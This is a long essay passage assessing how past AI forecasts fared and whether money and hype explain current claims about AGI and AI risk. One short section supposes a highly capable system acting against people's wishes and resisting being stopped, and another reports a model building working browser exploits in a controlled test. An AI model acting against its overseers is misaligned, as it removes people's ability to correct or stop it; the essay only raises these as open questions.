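Brooks complains that people in earlier AI booms believed their method was the last step, and he is partly right. Simon's circle believed this of heuristic search, and Rosenblatt of perceptrons. The complaint fits the makers of expert systems less well, because they mostly promised narrower programs. If expert systems are counted anyway, three methods have turned out not to be the last step, and Laplace's rule gives the fourth, scaling, a 1 in 5 chance of being it. That is a fair starting point, provided one then examines scaling itself.

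A smooth upward curve isn't enough to distinguish scaling from earlier AI progress. Dreyfus's man who climbed a tree to reach the moon could have plotted his height every minute and drawn a straight line towards the moon, but he had no reason to think the tree would keep going.

There are better reasons to think that scaling differs from the earlier methods. Heuristic search, perceptrons and expert systems all did well on small problems and struggled with larger ones, whereas neural networks got better as both the networks and the problems grew. Earlier systems each did one job, while the same few models now write software, prove theorems and play games they have never seen. Early AI also mostly reproduced what people could already do, such as proofs from a textbook. Nobody could have made an easy version of the Riemann hypothesis for a demonstration. Someone who gave the method a 20% chance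 of reaching AGI, and who thinks these results are five times as likely if it can as if it can't, should raise that chance to 56%. That still leaves a 44% chance that it can't, so Brooks may well be right.

The complaint is also more about methods than dates. A system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, search and proof-checking is already quite different from the language models Kaplan measured, and AGI might need another idea as big as any of those. If so, today's enthusiasts would be wrong about how the last step will be made, but they could still be right that AGI is close.

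The most informative evidence will come from work that computers can't grade. If scores in mathematics and software keep rising while several generations of models fail to improve at planning experiments, judging their own drafts or handling objects, this boom will have followed the old pattern from a much higher starting point. The comparison with the 1960s will be hard to defend if models keep passing tasks that employers chose themselves, as one model did with Epoch's charts.

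### What follows for risk

The loss formula has no term for what a system will do with its abilities. A model with a lower loss might be easier or harder to control, and the Riemann proof does not help determine which. Scaling results therefore leave open the central part of most risk claims, which is whether a highly capable system would act against people's wishes and whether people could stop it.

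The gains from scaling do remove one reason for dismissing claims about AI risk, the belief that the machines are too weak to do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. These attacks are far from an extinction threat, but no expert system could have built them.

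Mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment reduce some risks and increase others. A system that misreads its own results is less likely to carry out a long and subtle plan, but more likely to cause an accident if someone puts it in charge of a power station. The dangers are also hard to predict, even though the loss curve is regular. Developers can forecast a model's loss to two decimal places, but they can't tell from that figure whether the model will be able to break into a browser, so they have to train it first and find out.

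## Whether recent forecasts have promised too much or too little

According to the track-record argument, people should expect less of AI than forecasters promise. That is good advice only if forecasts are usually too optimistic, as Simon's and Minsky's were. Many forecasts made since 2016 can now be checked, and they have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while executives promised driverless cars years too soon.

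### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or beating people at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander graded the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

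Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 740 researchers. Nine milestones came sooner than the typical forecast, and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey ended, met five more milestones they had thought were four to ten years away.

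Alexander suspects that researchers call a fairly hard problem "about six years away" whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the median shift in their predicted dates was three years, halfway between the zero expected if they had kept their original dates and the six expected if they had always given the same distance. So the balanced result from 2016 may have been partly luck, because researchers who habitually say "six years" will seem skilled whenever that happens to be right.

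The surveyed researchers' worst miss may turn out to be in mathematics. Their forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second, but it did so by 2026. The 2016 survey also asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2061 for machines doing every task and 2138 for machines doing every occupation. Because these dates are 77 years apart, neither is much of a guide.

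### Forecasting tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias toward expecting too much or too little. But forecasters had expected too little progress on tests, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly high, though chance could explain that.

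The errors on computing power may not matter much, because some of those questions were about supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI. The forecasts also weren't very good, since about 30% of them did no better than treating every possible answer as equally likely.

The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated human extinction also included short-run questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have been settled. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

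| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of trusting the experts about AI. The four results share a cause, the general improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably not far above the individual ones. Multiplying them, which would give about 65, would treat the results as independent.

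The forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear connection with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The experts' better forecasts of test scores are therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk.

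A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, can help test whether only cautious people underestimate AI while enthusiasts overestimate it. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, it collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

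| Measure | Starting level | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
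| Americans who called computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The enthusiasts' forecasts were close on most of the tests, and were too low more often than too high. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure they were given was out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

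They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did. That rating is a company's judgement of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than a test score. The enthusiasts did clearly overestimate how much the public would share their concern.

### Cars, hospitals and dates for AGI

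Products that have to work among people have mostly come late. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by January 2026, and he judged that none of those had come true, even late.

Yet driverless taxis now carry a lot of people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was opening to the public in its 14th city by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

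Brooks doesn't count Waymo's cars as what the executives promised, because they send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. The cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog formed, and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

This helps to explain why tests and products have such different records. Suppose a taxi needs help at one junction in 1,000 and passes 20 junctions on each ride. Its 99.9% success rate would look almost perfect on a test, but at 51,000 rides a day, staff would have to answer about 1,000 daily calls for help.

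Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so a program that read every scan better than they do would still replace only part of their work.

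Some AGI forecasts have failed too. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist by the end of 2025, or within two years. Both dates passed without it. Anthropic's date for "powerful AI", early 2027, has not arrived yet.

A reader therefore can't apply one discount to every forecast. Subtracting a few years' progress from every prediction about AI's test performance would have made most of them less accurate, although adding a decade to every executive's date for driverless cars would have worked well. Economic forecasts are harder to classify. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but large effects on employment and total output have yet to appear.

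### Brooks's scorecard

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more of his predictions, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. He scored them early because he thought the outcomes were already clear. That left 19 open, including five for things he doesn't expect before 2050.

Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are easier to get right than the executives' promises because they are wrong only if something happens too soon, and stay right if it never happens. For example, he wrote in 2018 that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He scores the prediction as correct, though he also calls it "probably wildly optimistic". An executive with the same view of the future who had promised 30% *by* 2027 would have been wrong.

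One of his predictions did face that test. He had said that a driverless taxi service with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a major city would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he agreed that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because the service uses remote staff. But he allows remote staff in another prediction, that such services won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. If he had allowed them in both, he would have had to mark the first one wrong.

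His prediction about 50 cities will probably hold. He reasoned that Waymo would be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in a year. It had passed ten by September, but going from 14 cities to 50 in 2027 would still require more than threefold growth.

The scorecard is most informative about robots. Brooks expected more progress than he has seen on machines that help elderly people get out of bed or wash. He has decades of experience building robots, and many readers thought him too pessimistic in 2018. Since even he expected too much, forecasts from people selling such robots should be treated with a lot of skepticism. He also expected AI's "next big thing" after deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027. Large language models arrived on time, though he says he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

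### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be writing 90 percent of the code, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and decide on its overall design. People who repeat the prediction usually leave this out, much as people who quote Simon leave out his point about comparative advantage. Amodei also admitted in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series* that he might be "high on [his] own supply".

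The deadline for Amodei's prediction was between June and September 2025. Six months after he made it, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-written code, but the industry-wide change he had described had not happened. In an October interview, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams".

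Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around 90% of the code on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. These figures cover only code that engineers merged into a shared project. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if scripts that someone runs once and throws away also count.

John Gruber had marked his calendar to revisit the prediction after a year because he expected to laugh at it. When he returned to it in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its stock market filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a figure LeMagIT covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

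| Whose code | By September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | Probably true | True |
| All of Anthropic, merged code only | False | True |
| All of Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps true | Probably true |
| The whole software industry | False | Plausible, but nobody has a good count |

Amodei said "the code", not "our code", so the bottom row is the natural reading, and on that reading he missed his deadline. He also missed it on the narrower reading in the second row, by a year at most. That exactly fits Todd's rule of thumb that an AI executive's "six months" means six to 18 months. If Amodei's best guess was four and a half months and the true figure was 18, he was off by a factor of four, as Simon was when he predicted a computer chess champion. But Simon's prediction came true 30 years late, and a programmer choosing a career in 2025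 would have been much better off believing Amodei than ignoring him.

Redwood Research reads Amodei as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure, although he never stated the 65% himself. A doubter who gave failure an 80% chance would have assigned 2.3 times as much probability to the actual outcome as Amodei did. On the mathematical olympiad question, the experts assigned 3.7 times as much probability to the actual outcome as the superforecasters did. By this measure, caution hurt the superforecasters' accuracy on that question more than optimism hurt Amodei's here.

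Even a correct figure for the share of code AI writes may be a poor guide to how much faster people work. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that good companies check the code they keep, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the code, not that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs.

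### Scoring a sceptic and an alarmed writer

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots will be "all demo and very little product".

Marcus's predictions for 2026 look good so far, at least if AGI has to include physical work. But predicting that something won't happen within a year or two is usually safe. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of assuming nothing would change. Marcus also graded his own predictions, as Amodei and Brooks did.

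Gary Marcus did less well with the bolder claim in his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The essay also argued that neural networks would need to work together with symbolic methods. Systems that combine a language model with a proof-checking program are at least a partial success for that idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a mixed record too. In 2001 his institute guessed that sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, it would build an AI more capable than people. That was as wrong as anything the founders of AI predicted. He did better around the end of 2021, when he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. But this was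 one question, and he too may have thought AI was more likely to fail than to succeed.

None of this tests the claim Yudkowsky is best known for, that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The claim has no date, and nobody has built such a system. He did make a dated bet in 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair if the chance of AI ending the world by then is 50%. Humanity's survival to 2030 would count against anyone who thought the chance was that high.

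### People who changed their minds

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He then wrote in Vox that he worried AI was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the subject.

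He blames two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI was going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and preferred things people were already testing. But if banks and insurers stay quiet whether or not a big change is coming, their silence is hardly evidence against one.

Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who were worried about AI in 2015. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Actual investment was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews now works for the former Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, but anyone can check those figures. They are a reason to trust this group about how fast AI will grow, but a weaker reason to trust its views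 on catastrophe, because accuracy and beliefs about risk were unrelated in the 2022 tournament.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more recently. At the end of 2025 he thought models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, but becoming useful only at the slower pace doubters had predicted. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which supports his forecast only to the extent that computers can check AI research as easily as they check proofs.

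Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects AGI to take longer. Epoch AI cites him as an example of how people can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree about when AGI will come, if they disagree about how much the tests measure. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. A government that accepted Erdil's view would expect more time to prepare than one that accepted Patel's, but it would still have to plan for about a one-in-five chance of having little more than two years.

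## Money and publicity as an explanation of AI claims

Many of the executives who promised driverless cars too early were also seeking investment in their companies. Some critics think the same motive explains AI claims more broadly. In their view, researchers in the 1960s talked about thinking machines because they needed grants, companies now talk about AGI because they need investors, and warnings of human extinction are indirect advertising. If so, today's claims share an important feature with the failed ones, which is the motive for making them.

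### What insiders admitted

One of these critics' best quotations comes from Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory. In the 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser cites, he said that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This could happen if modest proposals lost to bolder ones, because applicants would then have to promise more the next year.

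By contrast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that the large sums going into AI might be attracting "hype and grifting", according to Dataconomy (2024). If both men are right, people exaggerate both when money is short and when it is plentiful, so the amount of money available is a poor guide to whether they will exaggerate.

Insiders on the 1984 panel about the "AI winter" judged the same boom differently. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott describes a worst case five years ahead in which the US military's self-driving vehicles fail to move, Japan gives up on its Fifth Generation project, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He didn't think this was very likely, but he wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

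Roger Schank, another panellist, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He had also told his colleague that the problems were fun and he wanted to work on them, so money wasn't his only reason for making the promises.

| Panellist | Stake in AI | What he expected |
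|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott | University research | Probably no winter, but enough risk to act on |
| Roger Schank | University research and a new software company | A backlash once large companies' AI groups disappointed them |
| B. Chandrasekaran | University research | A mild "AI dusk" |
| Ron Ohlander | Worked for DARPA, a major funder | Some failures, but continued government money |
| John McDermott | Helped create the expert system R1 | Disappointed users would learn from it and keep supporting research |

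Customers and funders cut back in the late 1980s, so Ohlander and John McDermott were too optimistic. Both had a stake in the boom, as the critics would expect, but they had also seen more working systems than most people, which could explain their optimism equally well. Schank had just started a company, yet he was among the most pessimistic. The panel took place at the field's own conference, where a public warning could have hurt everyone's funding, so at least some researchers were willing to speak against their financial interests.

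### How a promise binds people

Sociologists have studied how talk about the future affects what people do in the present. Members of the Expectations Network, which began in 2002, call this the dynamics of expectations. They argue that new fields often depend on visionary claims and that the early hype is often far out of proportion to the results.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people who had worked on transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed about to stop the human body from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to hold clinical trials in 1996. The interviews suggest how such a promise takes hold:

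1. Researchers describe a future treatment because they don't have a present one to show.
2. Drug companies invest, and patients' groups press for quick progress.
3. Officials plan for the promised version. One regulator recalled that a committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was expecting whole organs rather than brain cells.
4. Jobs and reputations come to depend on the promise, which makes doubts costly to express.
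5. If the treatment fails, the founders may already have profited from a rising share price, while investors and patients bear most of the loss.

A biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that "the pressure is to hype". They also found that scientists could be cautious about their results in the laboratory and confident about them in front of investors. They connect this with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". The people who produce knowledge know its weaknesses, and outsiders and rivals distrust it, so the people most certain of it are often those in between, who use it but didn't produce it. A scientist raising money acts as a user of his own results. For the same reason, an AI company's technical report on its model's failures may deserve more trust than its chief executive's forecast.

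Promises can also discourage scrutiny. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a 2024 paper on hype among AI researchers, argues that hype makes AI seem either wholly good or wholly bad, and that officials and journalists then stop examining the future they have been promised. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, considers AGI an extreme case of hype. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time can attract money for much longer because nobody can check it. This explanation fits vague talk of AGI better than dated forecasts, such as Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within six months.

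Pressure to hype a technology doesn't show that it will fail. By 2003 many of Brown and Michael's interviewees thought animal-to-human transplants had little future. In March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically edited pig kidney into a living patient for the first time, 28 years after the British company had expected to hold its trials.

### "Artificial intelligence" as a label

Bender says the name "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. She points out that the 1955 grant proposal presented its central claim, that machines could simulate intelligence, as a "conjecture", which let McCarthy and his co-authors build on the claim without defending it. The name also benefited from readers' familiarity with fictional robots. She argues that because it covers programs that fold proteins, play chess and produce text, it suggests that one flexible machine does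 all of these things.

*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, in Literary Hub, puts more emphasis on the Cold War. It describes the founders as seeking favour and funding for tools that could guide administrative and eventually military systems.

Bender explains persuasively why the name was useful. She adds that during AI winters, researchers often continue the same practical work under other names, much as Drew McDermott had imagined. But "conjecture" is an accurate word for something nobody has proved, and we can't tell from an attractive name on a grant application whether the research will succeed. Her objection to grouping unrelated programs is weaker than it used to be. A protein-folding program and a chatbot are still separate systems, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games.

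### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a 2024 paper on how to regulate AI that doesn't work, defines it as criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. One of its examples is software that supposedly reads people's emotions. A critic who warns that such software will manipulate whole populations has accepted the seller's claim that it works. If it doesn't work, the danger is instead that employers will reject job applicants because of a meaningless score.

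Vinsel's complaint was about critics, but other writers have since applied it to the companies. Vice introduced an interview with him by remarking that people say technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In this view, a company that says its product might destroy humanity is also telling investors that nothing else is as powerful.

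Another charge is that the warnings keep governments from addressing present harms. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies defend themselves very differently, by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

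Jones suspects that some companies want regulation because it would hurt their rivals, a strategy economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. That is about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in one quarter of 2026, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in the bank.

A California bill in 2024 offered a partial test. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would mostly not have applied to small companies. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain as an attempt to get costly rules passed, but it fits the suspicion that some companies are more willing to talk about danger than to accept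 laws about it.

### What the explanation predicts

The tobacco comparison reveals a weakness in the money explanation. If denying a danger and announcing one both count as signs of self-interest, then nothing a company says could count against the theory. To be testable, it has to predict something that might turn out false. There are three fairly natural predictions:

- People who profit from AI should make bolder claims than people who don't.
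- They should avoid statements and actions that cost them a lot.
- Bold claims should be rare when there is nothing to sell and no money to win.

The first prediction fits forecasts of AGI's arrival fairly well. AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, and company heads have recently been slightly too optimistic while most other forecasters were too cautious. However, people who believe AGI is near are also more likely to join an AGI company, so they may have held that belief before they had a stake in it.

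A financial stake in AI doesn't by itself predict what someone will say about its dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned of extinction, but leaders at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down, even though their companies also make a great deal of money from AI. Nick Clegg, for example, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted attention on its current problems. A defender of the money explanation could reply that a young company has to excite investors, whereas an established one has to reassure customers. That may be true, but then the explanation depends on the company's position as well as its stake in AI.

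*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but the paper found no evidence that the talk caused the increase. A simpler explanation, it suggests, is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made more people worry. It also points out that the 2023 statement had signatories from universities, politics and charities who don't share the executives' interests.

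People who warn about AI from outside the companies may have other interests. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to get elite institutions to take extinction by AI seriously. Some of these outside critics therefore depend on donors who already agree with them.

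The same newspaper reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI. If the warnings are meant as advertising to the public, they aren't working very well, though they might still impress investors and officials.

People with a stake in AI also tend to know more about it, which makes any comparison harder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes employees who work with unreleased models, spend evenings and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity, and sincerely believe both are possible. Outsiders see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", because their employers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone can believe in a danger and profit from talking about it.

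### Statements that cost something

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if someone who didn't believe it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose 60% of researchers who seriously fear extinction would sign an open letter about it, and 20% of those who don't would sign because it is good publicity. Researchers who fear extinction are then only three times as likely to sign as the others. Now suppose 2% of those who fear extinction would resign in a given year and give that fear as the reason, compared with 0.1% of the others. They are then 20 times as likely to resign and give that reason.

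Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, left Anthropic because he feared AI would wipe out humanity. Both gave up jobs that many people would want. But Hinton was 75 and already famous, and Coxon, with Anthropic on his CV, could probably find other well-paid work. Resigning also brought both of them public attention.

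Even when someone gives up a great deal to resign, the resignation is evidence only about what that person believes. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would. If that is accurate, his departure is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right. It does suggest that something he saw inside the company worried him, but the colleagues who stayed saw it too and may have judged it differently.

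Companies can also make statements that cost them money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

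These costs may be small. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the delay, and customers could keep paying for its existing models. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, the company probably lost little ground to its rivals. The announcement also came while Anthropic was promoting itself to stock market investors, some of whom may like a company that looks responsible. The pause on releases could be more expensive, because Anthropic can't charge the public for a model it hasn't released. If that pause lasted several months and drove customers away, it would be much better evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say.

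### Warnings from before there were products

The timing of early claims doesn't fit the money explanation very well. Simon predicted a computer chess champion in 1957, but ARPA, later the field's main American funder, was founded in 1958 and didn't support AI on a large scale until the 1960s. In the 1980s, when companies were spending far more on AI than ever before, hardly anyone published a forecast of human-level machines. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration fits the explanation better, since he presented the perceptron to reporters alongside the Navy office that was funding it.

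Risk claims also predate the industry accused of inventing them. I. J. Good, a mathematician with no AI product to sell, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll took the risk of a machine takeover seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and it became an influential book on how AI could threaten humanity's existence.

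Public fear of AI isn't new either. At the 1984 panel, the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop said that ordinary people at a seminar had told him their hopes and fears about AI. They feared that computers would spy on them, take their jobs or turn them into cogs in a machine. Waldrop thought the fears were as strong as the hopes and had some basis. The companies selling expert systems at the time had no obvious reason to spread these fears.

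Some critics accuse Elon Musk of raising alarms about AI to increase sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that this accusation "falls flat" because Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made it. This defence is weak because the date of the accusation has no bearing on Musk's motives, and $10 million was less than 0.1% of his fortune.

These examples refute the idea that AI companies invented the fear of AI to sell chatbots. Companies may still be repeating an old and sincere argument partly because it is useful to them. That would help explain why the argument gets so much attention today, but it wouldn't make the argument stronger or weaker than it was in 1965.

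### Sceptics have motives too

Yann LeCun worked for Meta during most of the years in which he dismissed talk of AI causing human extinction. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, the technology he says AI needs in place of pure LLMs. He therefore gains financially if people believe that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, just as OpenAI gains if people believe that its own approach will. Either LLMs will reach that level or they won't, so one of the two is right, and a financial motive can't be enough to show that a claim is false.

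Other doubters have smaller stakes. Jones's article appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign that asks readers for donations and invites them to march against AI. Academics can build careers on criticising hype, and journalists need readers. Brown and Michael noticed that when a researcher warned that a rival technology would disappoint like the last one, the warning made it harder for the rival to win support. Saying "we have heard all this before" can therefore also be a way to compete for money, even when the warning is honest.

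John Pierce may well have been right in 1969 that speech researchers used glamour to attract money, but the machines he called impossible were later built. A person with a strong motive to make a claim may make it whether or not it is true, so the fact that they made it is weak evidence. Readers need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker, such as a proof that outsiders have checked or a test that they have run.

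### Where the incentive matters most

People have a particularly strong financial reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Suppose investors think AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the company that builds it, and they want a return of 20% a year. If AGI is five years away, it is worth about $400 billion to them today, but if it is 20 years away, it is worth about $26 billion. A founder who predicts five years instead of 20 makes the company look about 15 times as valuable without changing the technology, and nobody can check the prediction until after the company has spent the money.

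Claims about products are almost as vulnerable. A company can show its best demonstration, leave out the failures and call an ordinary program "AI", and customers may need months to find out what they have bought. Valuations are more vulnerable in one way, because the people best placed to know whether a company is overpriced often own shares in it. An executive's date for AGI, or a claim that a new product will replace a whole department, therefore deserves strong skepticism until somebody outside the company has evidence for it.

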